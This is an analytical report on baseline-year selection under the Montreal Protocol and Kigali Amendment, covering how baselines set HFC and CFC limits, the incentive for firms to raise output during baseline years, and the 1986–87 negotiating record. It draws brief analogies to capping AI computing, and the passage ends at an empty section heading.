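# Baseline-year selection in the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment

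## What a baseline is and which years the treaty uses

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty under which countries limit how much of certain industrial chemicals they produce and consume. Each limit is a percentage of a baseline, which is the amount the country produced or consumed in one or more stated years. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. By 2009 every country had ratified it, a first for a multilateral environmental agreement, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's primer *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*

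Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and as solvents. Halons were used to put out fires. Both carry chlorine or bromine up to the stratosphere, where those elements destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which the parties accepted as a temporary substitute, replaced CFCs in many uses. HCFCs mostly break down lower in the atmosphere, and per tonne they do 88 to 98 per cent less damage to ozone than CFC-11, the usual reference chemical.

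Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone, because they contain no chlorine or bromine, but they are strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mostly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the Protocol to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026.

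The treaty has always had different rules for poorer countries. Under its Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per head could delay its compliance by ten years, "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". Such countries are called Article 5 parties, and "industrialised" here means all other parties. The Kigali Amendment divides the Article 5 parties into two groups. Group 2 consists of ten countries, most of them very hot: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain). Group 1 contains the rest, including China and Brazil.

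### What the treaty counts

The treaty defines production as the amount of gas a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and minus feedstock, which is gas that a factory turns entirely into another chemical. Recycled gas does not count as production. The original text, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), subtracted only the destroyed amount. The London Amendment, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes as *Annex II* (1990), also subtracted feedstock.

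Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it measures the new gas a country adds to its supply in a year rather than the amount it uses. An imported tonne counts in the year it crosses the border, even if it is stored and used much later.

A country combines its figures for different gases into a "calculated level" for each group of substances. It multiplies the tonnes of each gas by the gas's ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect on ozone relative to CFC-11, and adds the results. The consolidated treaty text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, gives halon-1301 an ozone-depleting potential of 10 and HCFC-22 one of 0.055. HFCs would all score zero, so the Kigali Amendment weights them by their warming effect over 100 years relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO2-equivalent,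 and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675.

### From baseline to limit

The rule itself is one multiplication:

limit in year t = r(t) × B

Here B is the baseline and r(t) is the percentage of B that the treaty permits in year t. The first step is often a freeze, which sets r at 100 per cent, and r then falls in stages.

Take an invented Group 1 country that makes no HFCs and imports all it needs. It imports 900 tonnes of HFC-134a in 2020, 1,000 in 2021 and 1,100 in 2022, plus 200 tonnes of HFC-32 each year, and exports nothing. Its average calculated level is 1,000 × 1,430 + 200 × 675, or 1,565,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The amendment also adds a fixed share of the country's older HCFC baseline, the HCFC component; suppose this comes to 435,000 tonnes. Then B is exactly 2 million tonnes. The percentages in the amendment's text, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat published as *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*,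 give these limits:

- 2024 to 2028: 2.0 million tonnes (100 per cent, the freeze)
- 2029 to 2034: 1.8 million (90 per cent)
- 2035 to 2039: 1.4 million (70 per cent)
- 2040 to 2044: 1.0 million (50 per cent)
- 2045 onwards: 0.4 million (20 per cent)

The limit applies to the weighted sum, so the country may change its mix of gases. The 2.0 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent would cover about 1,400 tonnes of HFC-134a or nearly 3,000 tonnes of HFC-32.

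If B were a tenth higher, every limit in the list would be a tenth higher too, including the last one, which has no end date. The CFC baseline stopped affecting the limit once r reached zero, but for HFCs r stops at 15 or 20 per cent, so the baseline will affect the limit indefinitely unless the parties change the schedule.

The parties have often changed the schedules but have usually kept the same baseline. The 1987 text would have cut industrialised countries' CFCs only to half of the 1986 level. Later meetings lowered the limit to 25 per cent of the 1986 level for 1994 and to zero for 1996.

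### The choices inside a baseline

To set B, negotiators have to choose both the calendar years and whether to use a single year or an average. A recession or a burst of stockpiling can badly distort a single-year baseline, while a three-year average reduces the distortion from one unusual year to a third. Under the treaty, industrialised countries have single-year baselines for everything except HFCs, and developing countries have averages over two, three or four years.

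Some baselines also include additions to the base-year figures. An industrialised country that had a CFC or halon plant under construction or on order in September 1987 could, under certain conditions, add the plant's output to its 1986 production. The HCFC baseline for industrialised countries includes a small percentage of their CFC consumption, which left some room for the use of HCFCs as substitutes to grow. The HFC baselines likewise include an HCFC component, which is larger.

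A ceiling can lower an Article 5 party's baseline. For CFCs and halons, the baseline is the party's average for the baseline years or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever is lower. The ceiling is 0.2 kilograms per head for the substances that the parties added in 1990. The baselines for methyl bromide, HCFCs and HFCs have no ceiling.

The treaty limits production and consumption separately, and for most substances each has its own baseline. If a country makes 100 tonnes and exports 80, its production is 100 tonnes and its consumption is 20. The country that buys the 80 tonnes counts them only as consumption. Some uses, such as methyl bromide for quarantine treatment, are excluded from both the baseline and the limit. The limits apply to countries, so each government decides how to divide its own among firms, for instance by issuing quotas.

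### The baseline years

A baseline is "past" if its years were over when the parties adopted the rule, and "future" if they were still to come. The table applies this test to every baseline the parties have set for a country's overall limits. "Original CFCs and halons" means the eight substances in the 1987 text, and "1990 additions" means ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

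| Countries | Substance | Baseline | Rule adopted | Years at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialised | Original CFCs and halons | 1986 | September 1987 | Past |
| Industrialised | 1990 additions | 1989 | June 1990 | Past |
| Industrialised | HCFCs, consumption | 1989 HCFCs plus 3.1% of 1989 CFCs (2.8% since December 1995) | November 1992 | Past |
| Industrialised | HCFCs, production | Average of the 1989 consumption sum above and the same sum for production | December 1999 | Past |
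| Industrialised | Methyl bromide | 1991 | November 1992 | Past |
| Industrialised | HFCs | 2011–2013 average plus 15% of HCFC baseline (25% for five countries) | October 2016 | Past |
| Article 5 | Original CFCs and halons, consumption | 1995–1997 average or 0.3 kg per head, whichever is lower | September 1987 | Future |
| Article 5 | Original CFCs and halons, production | The same, for production | September 1997 | 1995 and 1996 past, 1997 under way |
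| Article 5 | 1990 additions, consumption | 1998–2000 average or 0.2 kg per head, whichever is lower | June 1990 | Future |
| Article 5 | 1990 additions, production | The same, for production | September 1997 | Future |
| Article 5 | Methyl bromide | 1995–1998 average | December 1995 | 1995 almost over, the rest future |
| Article 5 | HCFCs, consumption (since replaced) | 2015 | December 1995 | Future |
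| Article 5 | HCFCs, production (since replaced) | Average of 2015 production and consumption | December 1999 | Future |
| Article 5 | HCFCs, both | 2009–2010 average | September 2007 | Future |
| Article 5, Group 1 | HFCs | 2020–2022 average plus 65% of HCFC baseline | October 2016 | Future |
| Article 5, Group 2 | HFCs | 2024–2026 average plus 65% of HCFC baseline | October 2016 | Future |

The baseline rules come from several instruments, cited here from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's texts. The Copenhagen Amendment (*Annex III*, 1992) set the baselines for HCFCs and methyl bromide in industrialised countries and left the developing countries' base years for a later meeting. The parties settled those in Vienna in 1995, in the first decision in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The same collection holds the 1997 changes that gave developing countries separate production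 baselines. The Beijing Amendment (*Annex V*, 1999) brought HCFC production under control. In 2007, *Decision XIX/6* replaced the developing countries' HCFC base year of 2015 with 2009–2010. The summary in *Annex F* lists the five countries with the 25 per cent HCFC component as Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Hydrobromofluorocarbons and bromochloromethane have no baseline because the parties banned them without phasing them down first. Industrialised producers have an extra allowance for supplying developing countries, and since 1999 most of it has had its own baseline, generally drawn from the late 1990s.

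For industrialised countries, every baseline uses years before the rule was adopted. The parties often chose the most recent complete year, using 1986 for a rule adopted in September 1987, 1989 for one adopted in June 1990, and 1991 for one adopted in November 1992. Sometimes they went further back, to 1989 for HCFCs and to 2011–2013 for HFCs.

Nearly every baseline for developing countries uses years that were still in the future when the parties chose them, but the amount of notice varied considerably. The 1987 rule was adopted just over seven years before the start of 1995, its first baseline year. In Vienna in December 1995, the parties chose an HCFC baseline year nineteen years away, while the 2007 decision came about fifteen months before its baseline began in January 2009. Group 1 had a little over three years' notice of its HFC baseline, and Group 2 had a little over seven.

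The 1997 production baseline for CFCs and halons is hard to classify. It looks like a past baseline because more than two and a half of its three years had gone by when the parties adopted it. But developing countries had known since 1987 that 1995 to 1997 would set their consumption limits, so they had reason to think those years would matter years before the parties adopted the baseline.

Group 2's baseline period, the last in the treaty, ends on 31 December 2026. The Secretariat will establish these countries' baselines from 2027, once they have reported data for all three years. Their freeze begins in 2028.

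One reason to use future baseline years is that a country where few households own a refrigerator consumes little refrigerant, and a past baseline would tie its later limits to that low level. The drawback is that factories and importers can change what they make or buy during those years, knowing that each year's tonnes will help set the limit for decades. Once the baseline years are over, a country can affect only how accurately it reports the figures. A cap on the growth of AI computing would face the same problem, because it would also need a reference period.

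## How a baseline year can reward higher production

Suppose a country with a three-year baseline makes or imports one extra tonne, measured in CO2-equivalent, in one of those years. Its average rises by a third of a tonne, and so does B. The limit in each later year t is a fraction r(t) of B, so it rises by r(t)/3 tonnes. With a baseline of n years, the increases are 1/n and r(t)/n tonnes.

One extra tonne in 2020, 2021 or 2022 adds a third of a tonne to B, which raises the country's limit every year from 2024. A Group 1 country's limit is 100 per cent of B for five years (2024 to 2028), 90 per cent for the next six, 70 per cent for five and 50 per cent for five. Over those 21 years the limits add up to 16.4 times B, and a third of 16.4 is about 5.5. The extra tonne therefore allows the country about 5.5 more tonnes by the end of 2044, then another 0.07 of a tonne a year indefinitely.

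The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's summary lists Group 2's limits as 100 per cent of the baseline for four years from 2028, then 90, 80 and 70 per cent for five years each. These limits add up to 16 times the baseline, so one extra tonne in a baseline year permits about 5.3 more tonnes in total by the end of 2046, and 0.05 of a tonne more each year after that. These totals, and the discounted figures and dollar amounts below, are this report's own calculations from the treaty's percentages.

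### What the extra permission is worth

Whether the extra tonne pays depends on what it costs now and what the permission earns later. Let L be the loss on the tonne, meaning its cost minus whatever it sells for. Let m(t) be the profit that scarcity adds to a permitted tonne in year t. If the limit does not hold supply down, m(t) is zero. With a discount rate d, and the extra tonne made in year s, the tonne pays if

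L < the sum, over all later years t, of r(t) × m(t) / (n × (1 + d)^(t − s))

The discount rate matters a lot because, for a tonne made in 2022, more than half of the extra allowance up to 2044 comes at least ten years later.

| Later tonnes permitted by one extra tonne in the last baseline year | Group 1, to 2044 | Group 2, to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 3.4 | 3.3 |
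| Discounted at 10% a year | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Suppose, for illustration, that scarcity adds $1,000 to the profit on each permitted tonne of HFC-134a in every year from 2024 to 2044. At a 5 per cent discount rate, an extra tonne in 2022 brings later profits worth about $3,400, so an importer could sell that tonne at a loss of $3,000 and still profit overall. If scarcity starts only in 2029, the later profits are worth about $2,000, and if it starts in 2035, about $900.

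The choice of gas also matters. A tonne of HFC-125 counts as 3,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about five times as much as a tonne of HFC-32. One extra tonne of HFC-125 in a single baseline year would let a Group 1 country use about 28 more tonnes of HFC-32 in total by the end of 2044. Anyone trying to raise a baseline cheaply would look for the gas with the smallest financial loss per tonne of CO2-equivalent.

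Averaging over three years weakens the incentive. If Group 1 had a one-year baseline and the same schedule, each extra tonne would permit 16.4 later tonnes instead of 5.5. This comparison overstates the difference, because a firm can add production in all three years, and adding a tonne in each raises B by a full tonne.

### The same incentive in emissions trading

Economists have studied this problem in markets for emission permits, where governments often give firms free permits according to their past output or emissions. (*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market of this kind for AI companies and includes allocation from a baseline period among its options.) In *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade*, Sterner and Muller (2007) modelled a firm that sells a good over several periods and can buy or sell permits. They compared "grandfathering", in which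 the base year stays fixed for the whole programme, with "updating", in which each period's permits depend on the period before.

Under grandfathering, the firm expands until the price of its good equals the cost of making one more unit plus the cost of the permits for that unit's emissions. Under updating by output, one more unit also earns ε free permits in the next period, and the condition becomes

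price + ε × (next period's permit price) / (1 + interest rate) = production cost + permit cost

The added term on the left acts as a production subsidy. A future HFC baseline has the same effect, with r(t)/n in place of ε and m(t) in place of the permit price, except that the reward comes in every later year instead of once. There is also nothing to offset this reward, because a Group 1 country faced no HFC limit until 2024, whereas the firm in Sterner and Muller's model must hold permits for its current emissions.

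Sterner and Muller found that firms also have less reason to cut emissions when their permits are based on past emissions. A firm that cuts emissions today gets fewer permits later, and if it expects permit prices to rise steeply, it may have no incentive to cut at all. The HFC rule has the same flaw. A Group 1 country that replaced a tonne of HFCs in 2021 reduced its later HFC limits by about 5.5 tonnes in total.

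When the total number of permits is fixed, firms seeking larger allocations drive up the permit price and take permits from one another, but total emissions stay the same. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, starts from a 2005 proof by Böhringer and Lange that continually updating allocations can still be efficient in a closed market with a fixed number of firms. The paper finds that updating still works much like a fixed base year when firms can enter and leave. Sterner and Muller are more critical because updating still subsidizes output under a strict cap, which wastes resources.

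The treaty sets each country's HFC limit from that country's own baseline instead of dividing a fixed world total, so neither version of the closed market describes it. If Brazil's baseline rises, no other country's falls, and the amount the world may use rises too. The closed-market result applies only within a country, once its national limit is set and the government is dividing it among firms.

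### When the reward disappears

Firms can increase production to raise a baseline only if they know or guess the baseline years in time. When the parties chose 2011–2013 for industrialised countries in October 2016, it was too late for factories to produce more in those years. But a past baseline gives less protection if firms anticipate it. Sterner and Muller warned that if regulators always hand out permits according to past use, firms will learn to raise their use before any rule exists. They pointed to plans for eleven coal-fired power stations in Texas as an apparent bet on future carbon permits.

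Some American HFC importers may also have imported extra in the hope of larger allowances. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which phases down HFCs and has the US Environmental Protection Agency divide the allowances among firms. For 2024 to 2028, the EPA (2023) based allowances on each firm's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, so importing more in 2020 or 2021 did not increase a firm's share. The agency thought that some companies had imported more than they needed, "gambling" that it would look at recent company data. It plans to revisit the method for 2029, which may give firms a reason to guess again which years will count.

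The limit also has to bind for the extra permission to have any value. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), a campaign group's commentary on plans before the treaty's fund, reports that South Africa consumed 10.0 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2024 against a baseline of 13.8 million. If consumption stayed at that level, the limit would not bind until 2035. One extra baseline tonne would then have permitted two useful tonnes by the end of 2044, worth about 0.9 of a tonne after discounting at 5 per cent. Ethiopia used only 58 per cent of its baseline in 2024. If its use also stayed level, its limit would not bind until 2040, and an extra tonne would have permitted less than one useful tonne by the end of 2044.

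Use may not stay level. Most of the country plans that the Environmental Investigation Agency reviewed forecast growth of 3 to 6 per cent a year, and at those rates South Africa would reach its limit between 2029 and 2032. Yet five of the eleven Group 1 countries with new plans, including Ethiopia, consumed less in 2024 than their average for the baseline years. The incentive depended on the growth that firms and governments expected in 2020 to 2022, which is harder to observe than what happened afterwards.

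Consumption can also be below the limit when the baseline years are already past. Refindustry, a trade news site, reported that the European Union's HFC consumption in 2024 was 60 per cent below its Kigali limit. A higher baseline would therefore not have benefited the EU that year.

Elsewhere the limit already seems to matter. Angola's reported consumption in 2024 was 19 tonnes below its limit of 3,878,000, a gap too small to be likely by chance. Either the limit held imports down or it influenced the figure Angola reported. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists Mali, Mongolia and Samoa as over their HFC limits in 2025. Mali's figure is almost four times its limit, but the Secretariat was still waiting for an explanation, and some earlier excesses turned out to be reporting errors.

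Finally, the incentive works only if whoever takes the loss also receives the later permission. The treaty sets the limit for a country, but a firm usually makes or imports the gas. Suppose a firm will get 10 per cent of its country's quotas whatever it does. Its extra tonne still raises the national limits by 5.5 tonnes in total, but the firm receives only about half a tonne and its competitors get the rest. Unless the government pays it, the firm has little reason to sell at a loss.

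The position reverses if the government divides quotas by output in the baseline years, as China did with its HFC producers. In the earlier example, the importing country's baseline of 2 million tonnes consisted of 1,565,000 tonnes of average HFC use and a fixed HCFC component of 435,000. If firms share the whole limit in proportion to their baseline-year imports, an extra tonne gives a small importer about 7 tonnes of later quota. Of these, 5.5 are added to the country's total limit and 1.5 come from competitors, because the firm also gains a larger share of the fixed component. Firms may therefore feel they have to import more to avoid losing quota to competitors.

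### Five possible causes of a rise

Baseline inflation is only one of the reasons why figures might go up in the baseline years.

| Cause | What happens to the gas | Could it happen with a past baseline? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real extra output | Firms make it and sell it cheaply | Only if firms guess the years | Low prices in the baseline years and a drop straight afterwards |
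| Inflated reports | It does not exist | Yes | Reports that exceed customs or factory records |
| New capacity | A new plant makes it and can go on doing so | Only if firms guess the years, unless demand justifies the plant | Plants ordered once the years were known, then left partly idle |
| Stockpiling before a limit | Firms store it to sell later | Yes | Stocks that grow until the limit starts and shrink afterwards |
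| Ordinary growth | Customers use it | Yes | A rise that matches equipment sales and continues after the baseline years |

Of these methods, inflating a report has the lowest L, which is close to zero apart from the risk of detection because nobody has to make anything. Ravindran and Aggarwal (2021) pointed out in *Kigali Amendment* that the treaty accepts a country's best estimate where it has no actual data, so a government could work backwards from current projections to a generous figure for past years. They show that this could happen, but not that it did. One of their examples is a proposed US production baseline of 375 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which was 157 million above US production in 2019. But the US formula adds shares of 1989 HCFC and CFC levels to the 2011–2013 average, so accurate figures could also produce a gap.

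A new plant is a bigger commitment, because its owner still has it when the baseline years end. The treaty's fund helps developing countries convert factories to other chemicals, but only if the capacity meets a cut-off date. According to UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, the date is 1 January 2020 for Group 1 and 1 January 2024 for Group 2, the first day of each group's baseline years. A plant built after the cut-off cannot get conversion money, but it can still raise its country's baseline. The higher baseline could be a large reward. Sterner and Muller cite an estimate from the early European carbon market that the free permits Germany, Denmark, Finland and the Baltic states gave to new energy plants were worth 70 to 105 per cent of the plants' fixed costs.

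Stockpiling and baseline inflation can look the same in the annual figures. Companies stockpile gas to have it when it becomes scarce, which makes sense whichever years set the baseline. The EPA found that American HFC imports in 2021 were about 215 per cent of the 2020 level, whereas the next largest jump since 2011 took imports to about 167 per cent of the previous year's level. Five companies accounted for about 97 per cent of the net increase in 2021. A general recovery in demand can't easily explain this, although imports may have been low in 2020 because of the pandemic.

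The EPA suspected firms of both stockpiling and trying to win larger allocations. The evidence for stockpiling is stronger, since one importer said it was still selling inventory built up before the phasedown. The firms had a plausible motive to seek larger allocations, and the timing fit, but the EPA had no direct evidence of what they intended.

IGas, a refrigerant importer, challenged the rule in court. It argued that the EPA should have counted 2020 and disputed the theory that firms had stockpiled. In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Pan (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the rule because 2020 was an unusual year and including it could disrupt the market. The court found those reasons sufficient, so it did not examine whether firms had stockpiled.

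### Why growth alone proves little

Global HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. At that rate it would rise by a third to a half over any three years, even if nobody tried to influence a baseline. We would therefore expect a large increase between 2019 and 2022 in a country that was still replacing HCFCs and buying more air conditioners. Baseline inflation is the difference between what the country produced and what it would have produced if those years had not counted towards its baseline, and nobody can observe the second quantity.

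The simplest way to make an estimate is to compare a country's figures with its own earlier trend, as the EPA did with the American imports. This works badly when something else changes at the same time, as happened when the pandemic disrupted both trade and demand during Group 1's baseline years.

Timing is a better way to tell baseline inflation from stockpiling. Group 1's baseline years ended in December 2022 and its freeze began in January 2024, so gas bought in 2023 could not raise the baseline but could still be stockpiled. A firm interested only in the baseline would cut back in 2023, while a stockpiler would have good reason to keep buying. HFC production and consumption in developing countries as a whole peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which presents the early fall as an achievement. Baseline inflation would also produce a fall in 2023, but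 the timing does not rule out the Secretariat's view. Countries may have begun replacing HFCs early, or customers may have been using up stocks they bought in 2022.

Comparing the two groups would help to separate these explanations. An extra tonne counted towards the baseline only in Group 1 from 2020 to 2022, and only in Group 2 from 2024 to 2026. If the baseline years drove production, each group's production should have grown faster than normal for that group during its own baseline years. A shock that hit both groups equally would not affect the comparison.

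The comparison has weaknesses. Group 2 has only ten members, some with fast-growing demand for cooling, so its normal growth may differ from Group 1's. The groups also trade with each other. If a Chinese factory raised its output in 2021 and sold the gas cheaply to the Gulf, consumption would rise in Group 2 as well, and the difference between the groups would understate the baseline's effect. Production figures avoid that problem but come from very few countries. Output of chemicals outside the treaty's HFC limits, such as the newer refrigerants called hydrofluoroolefins, could provide another check. If the same factories expanded those just as quickly, growing demand or cheap finance would be a more likely explanation than the baseline.

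## The 1986 baseline for CFCs and halons

Five weeks before the end of 1986, the United States proposed that every country freeze its emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals at that year's level. Later steps would cut emissions to 20, 50 and finally 95 per cent below that level. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which was organising the treaty talks, circulated the draft as *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986).

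A factory owner who read it that day could still have raised 1986 output, but only slightly. Five weeks are about a tenth of a year, so running a plant 20 per cent faster until the end of December would have increased its output for the year by about 2 per cent.

### The negotiating record

The talks opened in Geneva on 1 December. The European Community was also considering a 1986 baseline, but for a limit on production. Its discussion paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), argued that production limits were easy to enforce, whereas a quota based on use would need detailed trade data, which "are not available". The Community's model articles, which UNEP circulated as *Proposal by the European Community* (1986), offered a choice between the 1986 production level and another level for the treaty to fix.

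Canada and the Soviet Union proposed limits that were not based on past output. Canada proposed a world limit on emissions, with each country's share depending 75 per cent on its gross national product and 25 per cent on its population. The Soviet plan, in UNEP's *USSR Proposal for Article II* (1986), divided a world limit among countries by population and exempted developing countries. Making more CFCs would not have raised a country's limit under the Soviet plan, and would have raised it very little under Canada's.

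The US government rejected both ideas in a letter that UNEP (1987) circulated the following February. It thought such formulas were needlessly complex and that countries were unlikely to agree on one. It also thought most countries could readily obtain the production and trade figures its own plan required. This seems to contradict the European Community's view, but the American plan counted only gas traded in bulk, while a full measure of use would also have had to count the gas inside traded refrigerators and foam.

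UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records a delegate's warning that a freeze at 1986 production would give the existing producers a monopoly. An expert from a developing country similarly objected that a production limit would hurt countries that imported their CFCs and might later want to make them. Both objections apply to any past baseline year, because the baseline preserves that year's market shares as well as its total.

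The Geneva session also produced a proposal for a future baseline. The chairman, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, combined elements of the various plans in an informal note. It would have frozen production at the 1986 level or at a level set in the treaty and, some years later, capped each country's emissions at their level "in the year of entry into force", which was not yet known. Lang dropped the entry-into-force baseline from his next draft.

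When the negotiators met again in Vienna in February 1987, Lang asked them what base figure the limits should use. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that nearly all of them favored the best estimate of current production, meaning 1985 or 1986. One expert suggested a three-year average. Another said that any convenient year would do, since the scientific calculations were so imprecise. A third preferred a figure well below current levels, which would have turned the freeze into an immediate cut. Lang's new draft used 1986 throughout, although he marked its numbers as illustrative.

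By the April session in Geneva, the main proposals all used 1986 as the baseline but differed on how far and how fast to cut, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, wanted a freeze at 1986 levels in 1990, followed by a 20 per cent cut every two years until production reached zero in 2000. The United States wanted a freeze at 1986 levels that included halons. The European Community wanted a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, then a single automatic cut of 20 per cent.

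The Soviet expert did not join them. He reminded the meeting that his country had proposed leaving 1986 out of the treaty and referring only to "the appropriate years after the entry into force".

A group working on the formula for the limits also kept 1990 open as an option, writing "[1986] [1990]" beside the limit on consumption. The square brackets showed that governments had yet to choose. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which legal experts prepared in July, used 1986 in its main text. The experts noted in a footnote that some paragraphs would need redrafting if the Montreal conference preferred 1990, but the conference kept 1986.

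### The rule of September 1987

The final text, which UNEP issued in the conference's *Final Act* (1987), set separate limits on industrialised countries' consumption and production, each as a percentage of its 1986 level. The production limits were higher because a country could make an additional 10 or 15 per cent of its 1986 production for certain purposes.

| Step for industrialised countries | Start | Consumption limit, % of 1986 | Production limit, % of 1986 | Production limit with the allowance |
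|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | July 1989 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| First CFC cut | July 1993 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Second CFC cut | July 1998 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Halon freeze | January 1992 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The treaty permitted the additional production for two purposes. One was to supply the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, which had their own later limits based on 1995 to 1997. The other was "industrial rationalization", which meant moving production between countries to cut costs or to cover shortages after a plant closed.

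Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and used all of them at home. From July 1998 it could make up to 65,000 tonnes but consume no more than 50,000, so it would have to export the other 15,000. Since the allowance was a percentage of 1986 production, a country could not enlarge it by producing more in 1987 or 1988.

Countries that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could also transfer production to other parties or receive it from them. A transfer could take a country over its individual limit, as long as the combined production of the countries involved stayed within their combined limit. A small producer could therefore close its last plant and let a neighbour make the gas.

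All these limits depended on figures that some governments did not yet have. Each party had three months after joining to report its production, imports and exports for 1986, or "the best possible estimates" if it had no actual data. The conference also asked UNEP to convene experts within six months to make the figures comparable. The treaty did not yet give an ozone-depleting potential for halon-2402, one of the three halons, so a country that produced that halon could not have calculated its full halon baseline.

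### What a later base year would have changed

The Soviet remark in April is hard to interpret because the minutes record it in a single sentence. It may have meant that the limits should be percentages of output in some year after the protocol entered into force. A future baseline would have given industrialised countries a strong incentive to inflate their output in that year.

The treaty came into force in January 1989. If 1989 had been the base year, with the freeze starting in July 1990 and the later cuts keeping their dates, one extra tonne in 1989 would have permitted one more tonne in each of the three years of the freeze and 0.8 of a tonne in each of the next five. The total would have been seven tonnes by the middle of 1998, followed by half a tonne a year for as long as the 1987 schedule lasted. Factories would have had more than fifteen months to prepare between the Montreal conference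 and the start of the base year.

Even without any attempt to inflate the baseline, ordinary growth would have raised the limits. If output had grown by 5 per cent a year after 1986, a 1989 baseline would have been about 16 per cent higher, and an 80 per cent limit would have equalled about 93 per cent of 1986 output.

The remark could also have referred to the dates of the limits, with no base year at all. The Soviet proposal of December 1986 gave countries three years from entry into force to come down to a limit set by population, so extra output would not have raised a country's limit. This reading fits better because the expert had just referred the meeting to that proposal. The proposal would have removed the incentive to inflate output more completely than the 1986 baseline did, but countries with high consumption per head would have had to make much deeper cuts than those with low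 consumption.

The 1990 option differed from the others because a freeze would already have been in force that year. The July draft would have frozen production and imports, each at its 1986 level, within a year of entry into force, so with entry into force in January 1989 the freeze would have covered all of 1990. A country could not have raised its 1990 consumption by making or importing more than in 1986, but it could have done so by exporting less.

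With a later baseline year, a country could have raised its consumption limits by exporting less. For example, a hypothetical country makes 100 tonnes in 1986, exports 30 and imports none, so it consumes 70. In 1990 it again makes 100 tonnes and imports none but exports only 10, so its consumption rises to 90. A 1990 baseline would have made every later consumption limit 29 per cent higher than a 1986 baseline. Cutting exports could have added at most the amount the country had been exporting to its baseline.

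The records contain no explanation of why anyone wanted 1990. Missing data may be the reason, since a consumption baseline requires trade figures, and in July UNEP was still asking governments for estimates of their imports. Scientists had also examined a freeze at 1990 levels as one option. A UNEP paper for the negotiators reported that freezing world emissions of the main CFCs and halons at or below projected 1990 levels would keep ozone loss under 2 per cent by 2050. The calculation assumed that growth rates would not change much before 1990, and a rush to raise the baseline by producing more would have made that assumption wrong.

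### The exception for plants under construction

Article 2(6) lets some countries add a new plant's output to their 1986 production. It was not in the July draft, so the negotiators must have added it in the last two months of negotiations. The article sets five conditions, each of which limits a different way of enlarging the baseline. Negotiators of a cap on AI computing would face a similar decision about data centres under construction.

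The country must not be operating under Article 5. Developing countries that qualified for Article 5 had later base years, and a plant finished before or during those years would already count towards their baseline.

Construction of the plant must have begun, or the country must have signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987. The conference adopted the treaty that day, so nobody could read the final text and then order a factory to obtain a higher limit. But the date alone would not have stopped countries from signing contracts over the summer, since anyone following the talks knew by April 1987 that 1986 was the likely base year.

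The plant also had to be "provided for in national legislation" before 1 January 1987. A contract signed in the summer of 1987 therefore counted only if the country had put the plant into law by the end of 1986. The US draft appeared on 25 November 1986, so a country reacting to it had about five weeks to plan a factory and pass the necessary law.

The condition also excluded most plants in market economies, because companies there seldom need legislation to build chemical plants. The article names no country, but its terms fit the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 had the force of law.

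The country had to complete the plant by 31 December 1990, which was also the last day of the Soviet five-year plan. Without a deadline, a government could have delayed an approved plant for many years and still claimed its output, or kept expanding the plant under the original approval.

Finally, the new output must not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head. World production of the three main CFCs in 1985 was about 940,000 tonnes, or roughly 0.2 kilograms per person, so the ceiling was generous. A country of 100 million people that consumed 40,000 tonnes could use another 10,000 tonnes from its new plant before reaching it. Exports do not count as consumption, so the ceiling did little to limit production for export.

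Article 2(6) lets a country add "the production from such facilities" to its 1986 production, but none of the five conditions specifies which year's output counts. The owner of a qualifying plant therefore had a reason to maximize its output in whichever year the government used for the calculation. For these few plants, the 1986 baseline depended partly on production after 1986. The earlier dates limited how many plants could benefit, and the ceiling limited how much of their output the country could consume.

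### Whether 1986 was meant to prevent a production rush

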